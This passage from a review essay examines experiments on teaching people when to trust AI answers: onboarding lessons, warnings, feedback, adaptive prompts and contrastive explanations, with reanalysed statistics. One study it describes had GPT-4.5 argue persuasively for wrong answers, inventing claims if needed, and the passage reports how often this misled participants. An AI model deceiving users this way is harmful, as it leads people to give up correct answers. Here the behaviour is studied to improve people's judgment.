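Mozannar and colleagues prove that, for a learner who behaves like the simulated one, the chosen examples remove at least 63% of the mistakes that the best possible set of the same size would remove. Real learners may behave differently, and the program also needs information about their habits and abilities. Simulated learners taught with 30 examples ended up 6.4 points short of perfect choices about when to rely on the AI when the program knew both, and 13.5 points short when it didn't know their abilities. Without teaching,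 they were 16.7 points short.

In the experiment with real people, the program had no information about their habits or abilities. The 150 participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages from which the researchers had removed a helpful sentence. They could type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI to be always right on some of 11 topics, such as music, and always wrong on the others.

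One group of 50 worked through nine of the program's examples. They answered each question, then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and the better choice. Next they saw the two contrasting questions and ten words typical of the topic, and wrote a rule in their own words. They could reread their rules during the test, so they didn't have to remember them. A second group wrote rules about examples chosen by a different method, without seeing contrasting questions or typical words. A third group had no lesson, but could see the AI's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it.

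| | Lesson with contrasting questions | Lesson without them | No lesson, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrote accurate rules** | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |
| **Overall score, out of 100** | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| **Score on questions they answered themselves** | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| **Score on questions they handed over** | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| **Handed over when the AI would be right (estimate)** | 60% | 47% | 61% |
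| **Handed over when the AI would be wrong (estimate)** | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| **d′ (estimate)** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The estimates are calculated from the published scores. Each person had seven test questions that the AI would get right and eight that it would get wrong. People in the first column handed 55.2% of their questions to the AI, or about 8.3 each, and the AI got about half of those right. They therefore handed over about 4.2 of the seven questions the AI would get right and 4.1 of the eight it would get wrong.

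The lesson with contrasting questions helped more people find the right rule, and they did better on the questions they kept for themselves. But they were hardly better than chance at choosing which questions to hand over to the AI. Their d′ was slightly higher than that of the group without contrasting questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The third group's higher d′ probably comes from seeing the AI's answers, so it doesn't show that the lesson did harm.

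Of the 25 people in the first group who missed the right rule, 14 wrote one that was too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. For instance, someone might write that the AI is good at questions about people when it is good only at questions about musicians. People with accurate rules had better overall scores (62.8, against 53.5 for the others), though careful people would probably write better rules and score higher anyway. Even people with accurate rules often didn't follow them.

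In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to find the rules, because only half the learners had found the right one. They recorded how 25 people used an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. A program then found ten groups of similar photographs where people relied on the AI too much or too little. The language model described each group by comparing photographs in the group with photographs outside it.

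The program then looked for photographs that the description fitted badly. For example, the language model described one group as highways at night, in any weather. The program found that this description was also close to a photograph of a busy city street at night, which wasn't in the group. After two rounds of such corrections, the description said that the highway was uncongested.

In the training, learners judged one photograph from each group and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description of the group, whether to use the AI for it, and how accurate people and the AI were on it. The researchers tested the method on the photographs and also on multiple-choice exam questions, which people answered with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model:

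| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| **People alone** | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| **People with the AI, no training** | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| **People with the AI, after training** | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The training raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 points. People also used the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%. Since they and the AI were about equally accurate, using it more often at random would have made little difference to accuracy. The gain probably came from better choices about when to use the AI (better discrimination) or from practice at spotting traffic lights.

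Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice doesn't explain the improvement, because another group practised with feedback but without the descriptions and didn't improve significantly. But that group reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance.

The training made no clear difference on the exam questions. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations included a statement that it couldn't give an answer, so people may already have known when to doubt it. The AI was also so much better than people working alone that accepting nearly all of its answers was a good policy, which left little room for training to help.

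### Showing people that mistakes happen

Some lessons mainly teach that the learner or the AI can be wrong. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, wanted to help people who overrate themselves, because such people may reject good advice. Their 249 participants answered logic questions alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They did six questions, a four-question tutorial, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

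In the tutorial, half the participants saw the right answers. If they had chosen a wrong one, they also read why it was wrong and why the right one was right. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Participants also estimated how many questions in each set of six they had got right, so He and colleagues could tell who had overrated or underrated themselves. These are the results for people who took the tutorial:

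| Before → after the tutorial | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| **Took right advice after a wrong first answer** | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| **Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice** | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

A change in response bias alone would improve one of the bottom two rows and worsen the other. Here both rows rise for people who overrated themselves and fall for people who underrated themselves, which looks like a change in discrimination. The losses met the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but the gains didn't. He and colleagues suggest that people who learnt they were better than they had thought may have begun to feel superior to the AI.

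A simpler explanation is *regression to the mean*. Someone who gets a lucky high score on the first six questions is more likely to count as having underrated themselves, and will probably score lower on the next six even if the tutorial has no effect. The reverse is true of someone who gets an unlucky low score. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as we would expect from luck alone. The table covers only people who took the tutorial, so it can't separate the effect of the tutorial from that of luck. A fairer test would sort the people without feedback in the same way and compare the changes.

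Comparing everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't is more reliable, and this comparison found no significant difference on the last six questions. The tutorial could still have helped some people and hurt others by equal amounts, but the evidence for this is weak. Each set of six questions also contained only two wrong suggestions, so the bottom row is based on at most two decisions per person.

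Researchers at the same university in Delft then tried a lesson about the AI's mistakes. In He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), *To Err Is AI!*, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right on 80% of them. The AI highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. In the training, people "debugged" eight of its judgments by correcting the highlights and saying whether the judgment was right, and then saw what they had missed. Half of the eight judgments were right, and half had helpful highlights.

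After the training, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI was right and they had first disagreed with it, they accepted its judgment 30% of the time, down from 38%. When the AI was wrong and they had first been right, they kept their own answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

The training may not have caused the fall. Another group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback, and the changes in reliance and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The session took 51 minutes on average, so people may have been tired.

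The mix of examples could also have discouraged people from relying on the AI. It was right on only half of the training cases, because the researchers wanted to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing how accurate it was. But people already underestimated it, thinking it was right on about 5.8 reviews in ten when it was right on eight. If a teacher shows equal numbers of right and wrong answers to make comparison easier, they should also tell learners how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use.

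Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied how to introduce an AI to people without medical training. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) In a preregistered experiment, 418 people in the UK saw 15 photographs of skin lesions. With each one they saw the AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Before this, each person got one of five introductions:

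| Introduction | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Basic** | None |
| **Positive** | Two confident predictions |
| **Negative** | Two unconfident predictions |
| **Both** | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| **Limits** | One of each, plus distorted copies of the images |

Rotating or blurring a photograph, or changing its brightness, could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. An image and its distorted copy make a good near miss because they are alike in everything that should matter to the prediction.

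Positive and negative examples had the same effect on trust. People who saw the system's limits rated individual predictions differently from those who had the basic introduction, but not consistently across measures. Their general trust in the system didn't differ once the researchers adjusted for how trusting they were at the start. The experiment measured ratings, not decisions to accept or reject predictions, so it can't show whether discrimination or response bias changed.

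Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which isn't surprising because participants never learnt which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. This conclusion depends partly on their measure of calibration, which was usually the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. The AI did better on some sets of cases than on others, so the gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. In the ratings of individual predictions themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

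### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

The simplest training is a sentence telling people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning with 131 people. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples, and others sorted real photographs from AI-generated ones. They first did this alone, and on another day with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right 90% of the time at first, declined to 45%, and then recovered.

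Everyone heard that the AI was good but could make errors. Half also heard that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting these errors, and that people should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau calculated a d′ for how well people sorted the images, not for how well they told good advice from bad. The AI's help raised it by 0.85 for people given the sceptical instruction and 0.89 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Correct advice helped the sceptical group less than the others (1.4 against 1.5), and this difference is more certain. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally.

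The instruction therefore did slightly more harm than good, but it hardly changed what people did. The sceptical group followed 76.8% of the advice and the other group 77.8%. Together, the groups followed 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 for telling right advice from wrong. These figures include advice that people already agreed with.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings can help. In three experiments with 616 people in total, participants decided whether invented tissue samples showed a disease by looking at the proportion of dark and light cells. Most had help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. Those who read about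 the errors were less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, and less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later classified samples alone.

A general warning about AI errors and biases also worked in the second experiment. In the third, however, warned people still made more errors than people without AI.

That last result may explain why warnings helped here and not in the experiment with shapes and photographs. People could do this task well on their own, so a warning only had to make them look at the cells. Rejecting correct advice also did little harm, because their own answer would usually have been right too. Sorting the shapes and photographs was harder, and people who rejected advice there often had no better answer. A user who asks a chatbot for a museum's opening date is in a similar position, unless the warning leads them to check.

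Research on false news gives another reason for caution. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of online games that teach players how misinformation works. The games had seemed to make people better at spotting false news. The reanalysis measured players' ability to tell true news from false separately from their general tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, players had only become more likely to call any item false.

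### Training for people who use chatbots

The few trials with chatbots have not directly tested whether people can catch a fluent mistake. Zhou and colleagues showed people cards about health risks and then measured only their attitudes. In Clerc and colleagues' test of their school workshop, the poor answers came mostly from incomplete questions. The trial that used exam questions with GPT-3.5 came closest, but its lessons covered which subjects the model was weak in, and they had no clear effect.

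Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, reviews how students of software engineering learn with AI and recommends much more varied practice. Students should meet these kinds of output again and again:

| Output | What it could teach, with the museum as an example |
|---|---|
| **Right** | A fluent answer can deserve trust (1986, with a link that confirms it) |
| **Obviously wrong** | Some mistakes need no checking (a date before Bob Marley was born) |
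| **Subtly wrong** | A small mistake can look just like a right answer (1987) |
| **Plausible but unsuitable** | A true answer may not fit the purpose (the year the house was built) |
| **Right for the wrong reason** | A right answer can have poor support (1986, with a link to a page that doesn't mention it) |

The museum examples are not Mahmoud's. The last two rows are useful because d′ and c don't account for them. An experimenter would mark accepting 1986 as correct, whether or not the person had noticed that the link didn't support it.

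Mahmoud also recommends that students have independent ways to check an AI's answers, such as tests and documentation. The review cites no trial of these recommendations, but it describes a study in which stronger beginners at programming could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling ones followed them and fell further behind. If chatbot users are similar, those who most need a lesson on when to rely on AI may have the least knowledge to apply it.

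### Whether anyone has tested comparison directly

No published experiment seems to have taught AI users by structured comparison and then measured their discrimination and response bias. One may exist under another name, since researchers also call this kind of training "onboarding" or "machine teaching". Several of the programmes do contain part of the method:

| Programme | What learners could compare | What is missing |
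|---|---|---|
| **Chosen examples** | A question with one just inside and one just outside the limit of the lesson | The other taught group saw different examples and no typical words |
| **Rules from a language model** | Photographs from the same group | The language model did the contrasting, and learners read the result |
| **Tutorial on logic questions** | Their own wrong answer with the right one | The explanation was about the puzzle, not about when the AI fails |
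| **Debugging** | Right and wrong judgments, with helpful and unhelpful highlights | The cases came one at a time, and nobody asked for a comparison |
| **Limits of the skin-lesion model** | An image with its distorted copy | No group saw the same images separately, and nobody had to accept or reject a prediction |

Unlike the experiments with negotiators, none of these had one group compare the same cases that another group studied separately.

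Neither of the two programmes by Mozannar and his colleagues had learners compare cases and then read the rule. In the first, learners saw contrasting questions but had to find the rule themselves, and half of them did not find it. In the second, they read the rule without having to look for any contrast. Research in other subjects suggests doing both, with the comparison first.

An experiment to test this could use an AI with known weak spots and divide learners into four groups:

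| Group | What learners do |
|---|---|
| **Comparison** | See a right and a wrong answer side by side, write how they are alike and how they differ, then read the rule |
| **Separate study** | See the same two answers on different pages, write about each, then read the same rule |
| **Rule only** | Read the rule and practise applying it |
| **No training** | Spend the same time on an unrelated task |

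The difference in results between the first two groups would show the effect of comparing, provided both groups got the same feedback on which answers were right, the same amount of time and equally polished answers. The experimenter should also tell everyone how often the AI is wrong. The rule-only group is needed because eighth-graders who learnt stated rules for judging websites did as well as those who compared two readers. All four groups would then accept or reject new answers, some right and some wrong, so that the experimenter could calculate d′ and c for each group. A second test some weeks later, with no reminder of the lesson, would show whether people still used it.

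Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in discrimination between comparing and separate study, or about 100 to detect a difference of 0.4. Research in other subjects suggests the benefit of comparing lies in that range. The experiments by Mozannar and his colleagues had about 50 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations.

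## Feedback and help while people use AI

All the lessons in those experiments came before people used the AI on their own. People might also learn good judgment from experience, if they found out after each answer whether the AI was right. Or the tool could help them while they decide, for example by showing an argument against its own answer, so they would have no lesson to remember. If either works well, teaching people beforehand may add little. The weak results of several onboarding programmes fit this view, as does how quickly lessons fade.

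### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on learning from experience. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions and said how sure they were. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, even if it had to make things up.

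In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some groups saw the right answer after each conversation as feedback, and others did not.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
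|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: one the participant was unsure of** | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2: one the participant was unsure of** | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3: one the participant was sure of and had right** | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **Experiment 3: the same** | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| **Experiment 4: one the participant was sure of (AI adviser)** | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
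| **Experiment 4: the same (human adviser)** | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the strictest test because its 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. On the fifth question, students were on average 95% sure of a right answer, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. With feedback, 67% gave up their right answer when the adviser had a perfect record, and 21% did when it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

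Half of these students saw a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. Fewer of them changed their answers, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the adviser that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn from an adviser's record even when there is no argument to judge, if somebody tells them the correct answers.

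Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it also made them more vulnerable to the good adviser's first mistake, which misled 67% of them, compared with 38% of people without feedback. They had learnt how much to trust the adviser, but not which of its answers to trust. The first experiment shows this more directly. In its fifth conversation, the adviser was right for about half the participants and wrong for the rest. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a d′ of about −0.2, which is not reliably different from zero. Participants did somewhat better in the fourth experiment, where they felt sure of their own answers. The AI adviser in that experiment, GPT-5, persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.4.

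Trust in the AI also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when participants knew nothing about their adviser, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI came round to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. A good record could add little to that, and most of the learning consisted of losing trust after bad advice. Some people lost trust and followed the advice anyway. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% came round to its fifth answer. (They were so unsure of their own answers that Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%.)

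### Why experience alone teaches so little

Without feedback, participants could compare the adviser only with their own opinions. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each person felt sure of all four answers, but had two right and two wrong:

| | On the two the participant had right | On the two the participant had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser that is always right** | Agrees | Disagrees |
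| **Adviser that is never right** | Disagrees | Agrees |

Each adviser agrees twice and disagrees twice, so the two records look the same to someone who doesn't know the answers. Only the arguments could reveal the bad adviser, and to some extent they did. In the third experiment, among people who got no feedback and at first disagreed with the adviser, 81% were persuaded when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But those who had resisted the false arguments trusted the adviser no less by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

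People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Yaniv and Kleinberger had people estimate the years of historical events with an adviser's help. Someone who knows roughly when the United States adopted its constitution can see that 1450 is far off. The wrong date for Bob Marley's museum was off by only one year, so people would have to look it up to notice the error.

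Everyday users seldom find out which of an AI's answers were right. They usually ask about things they don't know, and the results of advice on diet or careers come late and have many causes. Ryser and colleagues found that people say they adjust their trust in language models through experience. But they often check only the answers that matter to them professionally or personally, and tend to accept the rest. A user could therefore feel well informed about a system after years of use, despite having missed most of its mistakes.

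This supports one feature of comparison exercises, which is that the cases come with the answers known. A teacher who showed the two museum dates and never revealed which was right would put learners in much the same position as the students without feedback. (They would at least know that one of the two was wrong.)

Verdicts alone, with no comparing, changed how far people trusted an adviser after only four cases, so exercises that compare cases have to teach something more, such as the kind of question on which the AI fails. The experiments can't show whether comparing would teach this, because the advisers' mistakes did not depend on the subject. Learners might have spotted one difference by comparing conversations. The AI used mathematics and scientific laws more often when it argued for right answers, and phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but..." more often when it argued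 for wrong ones. However, it had been told to argue for the wrong answers, and unintended mistakes may look different.

Learners also stop getting feedback on whether the AI was right when the lesson ends. They need to be able to check its answers themselves, which is another reason to teach them to open a source and look for the exact claim.

The experiments exaggerate the contrast between good and bad systems, since no widely used chatbot is wrong every time. Five conversations are enough to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, but not one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 97% of the time. Jones and colleagues also did not pay participants for accuracy, and every group without feedback consisted of students at one American university.

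### Arguments and pauses at the right moment

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested help that depends on how much the user trusts the AI at that moment. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. On each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, decided whether to switch, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

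Trust affected their next decision. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore gave people a push in the opposite direction:

| User's trust | Help | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
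| **Below 5** | An explanation supporting the AI's answer | 9% to 38% lower | 10% to 19% higher |
| **Above 8** | One or two reasons why the AI might be wrong | 19% to 36% lower | 8% to 20% higher |
| **Below 5** | The message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Above 8** | A ten-second wait before the user can decide | Lower | Higher |

The ranges cover different tasks and compare people who had the same level of trust, with and without the help. Showing explanations on every problem worked less well, and explanations that supported the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate. People may stop reading explanations that always appear.

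*Inappropriate reliance* here means the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted, on problems where they had first disagreed with the AI. In the notation used earlier, that is (1 − H) + F. This total can fall because people discriminate better or because an extreme response bias is corrected. Suppose a distrustful user accepts 35% of right advice and 11% of wrong advice, a total of 76 points. If an encouraging explanation only makes them more willing to accept advice, they might move to 60% and 28%. The total would fall by about a tenth, to 68, while d′ stayed at 0.84. Some of the smaller improvements may have come about this way. Users are still better off, and an interface that corrects a bias only when it is extreme avoids the main fault of a general warning, which makes already cautious people more cautious.

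It is also unclear how much the supporting explanations helped by themselves, because users had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. A ten-second wait with no explanation was enough to help trusting users.

The method also worked with a real language model. When 60 people answered science questions with help from a small version of Llama 3.1, those whose trust was low or high gave the right final answer 67.8% of the time with the adaptive help and 58.4% without it. But the method requires a measure of each user's trust. Participants reported theirs after every problem, which few chatbot users would tolerate. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with the trust people reported.

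### Comparison built into the tool

An argument against the AI's answer gives the user something to compare it with. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems too hard for their participants to solve, taken from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates:

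| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **An argument for it** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Arguments for and against it** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **A summary of the model's reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **The model's full reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

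Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ column doesn't support that, because the full reasoning did about as well. Response bias (c) differed more clearly. The full reasoning and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, while the two-sided arguments left c unchanged. With only about 100 judgments behind each rate, the differences in d′ could all be due to chance. Still, an earlier study of fact-checking also found that showing people evidence on both sides of a claim reduced their over-reliance on a language model when it was wrong.

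An explanation can also compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably give. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. The *contrastive explanation* is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To write such explanations, the researchers first trained a second model on other people's choices to predict the likely human answer. The explanation covers only the points on which the two choices differ.

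This makes it much like a near miss. Participants did five problems alone, 14 with help and five more alone:

| | Contrastive explanation | Ordinary explanation | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers with help** | 56% | 58% | 31% |
| **Right answers alone afterwards** | 47% | 39% | 32% |
| **Accepted the AI's wrong suggestions** | 58% | 58% | – |

People who read contrastive explanations became better at the task itself and outperformed people who read ordinary explanations by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60). This is similar to the benefit of comparing cases in other subjects. But they were no better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, perhaps because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too, so people were comparing two bad choices. Other AI tools that give a wrong answer may also offer a wrong alternative.

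Buçinca and colleagues tested people's skill only minutes after the help ended. That skill may last no longer than what people learn from other brief lessons, though these participants at least had to understand a difference. In Rani and colleagues' month-long study of news headlines, a chatbot argued for the verdict, and people did worse on their own at the end than at the start.

The simplest way to build in a comparison is to show answers from several AIs. Some commercial tools already send one question to several models and display the replies side by side. If two models gave different years for the Marley museum, the user would notice the conflict without having to remember a lesson.

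Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, one piece at a time. People predicted outcomes such as whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved people's accuracy, but five improved it no further. If the advisers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five, so the extra two could have helped. But the advisers learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some mistakes.

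When the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. So comparing answers helps users notice a conflict but doesn't show them which answer is right, and it can falsely reassure them when all the answers agree. Buçinca and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a second AI suggestion or a second opinion reduced over-reliance, but only in some situations.

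A user can settle a conflict by comparing the answers with the source. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people checked details that an AI had supposedly taken from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some people had the whole article, some had its three most relevant paragraphs, and some had a language model's explanation. The explanations made checking faster, but people who had them missed more errors. Those with the paragraphs also worked faster than those with the whole article, and judged the answers about as well. Irons and colleagues think the whole article may still be better for more complex details.

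Breaking advice into parts does not guarantee better judgment either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on splitting an AI's advice by modality (the kind of data, such as text or images). Between the two ends of the range of designs, each one-point rise in the share of right advice people followed came with a 0.88-point fall in the share of wrong advice they rejected. The fall would have been one point if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The designs therefore changed how readily people agreed with the AI (response bias) but hardly changed how well they told right advice from wrong (discrimination). Accuracy still rose because the AI was right 75% of the time.

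### A lesson, a tool or both

Most readers of the fortress story knew the solution but didn't think of it until somebody gave them a hint. Help from a tool avoids this problem. A pause or an opposing argument is a hint about the answer the user is judging at that moment, so the user doesn't have to remember a lesson or transfer it to a new case. But the help disappears when the user switches to another chatbot or the company changes the design, and a user who has always had it may not know what to do without it.

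People can apply a lesson wherever they use AI, as long as the tool's mistakes follow the pattern taught. But they can forget the lesson or not think of it when they need it. Where an organisation controls the software, as a hospital does, it probably makes sense to start with help built into the tool. A school can't control which chatbots its pupils use at home, so it has more reason to rely on lessons.

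Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments provide a little evidence on combining these approaches. All participants got feedback after every problem, and the adaptive help improved their decisions further. Feedback alone was therefore not enough to correct very high or low trust, at least within 30 problems. But the results don't show how well the help would work without feedback, which chatbot users normally don't get.

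Evidence on combining lessons with help from a tool is less direct and comes from studies of who benefits. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested an AI that looked for flaws in people's reasoning about house prices. It reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more good advice and found the task more demanding. Over-reliance fell mostly among people who were more educated, knew more about the subject or were very familiar with AI. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who scored high on open-minded thinking gained more from the contrastive explanations.

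These results fit the idea that a lesson would prepare people to use the help, but knowledge and open-mindedness weren't randomly assigned, and people who know more or are open-minded differ in other ways too. Jones and colleagues also found that participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead in it. Participants who liked effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead, but it isn't clear that a short lesson could teach people to like it.

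No published experiment seems to have tested a comparison lesson and help from the tool both separately and together. Such an experiment would need four groups, which would get the lesson, the help, both or neither. All four would then judge new answers without help, to show what people retained when the tool changed. If calibration comes only from the interface, the group with both would do no better than the group with the help alone, and both groups would lose their gains once the help stopped. If the lesson prepares people to use the help, the gain from having both would exceed the sum of the two separate gains. Detecting an extra gain of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people per group, twice as many per group as a two-group comparison needs to detect a difference of that size.
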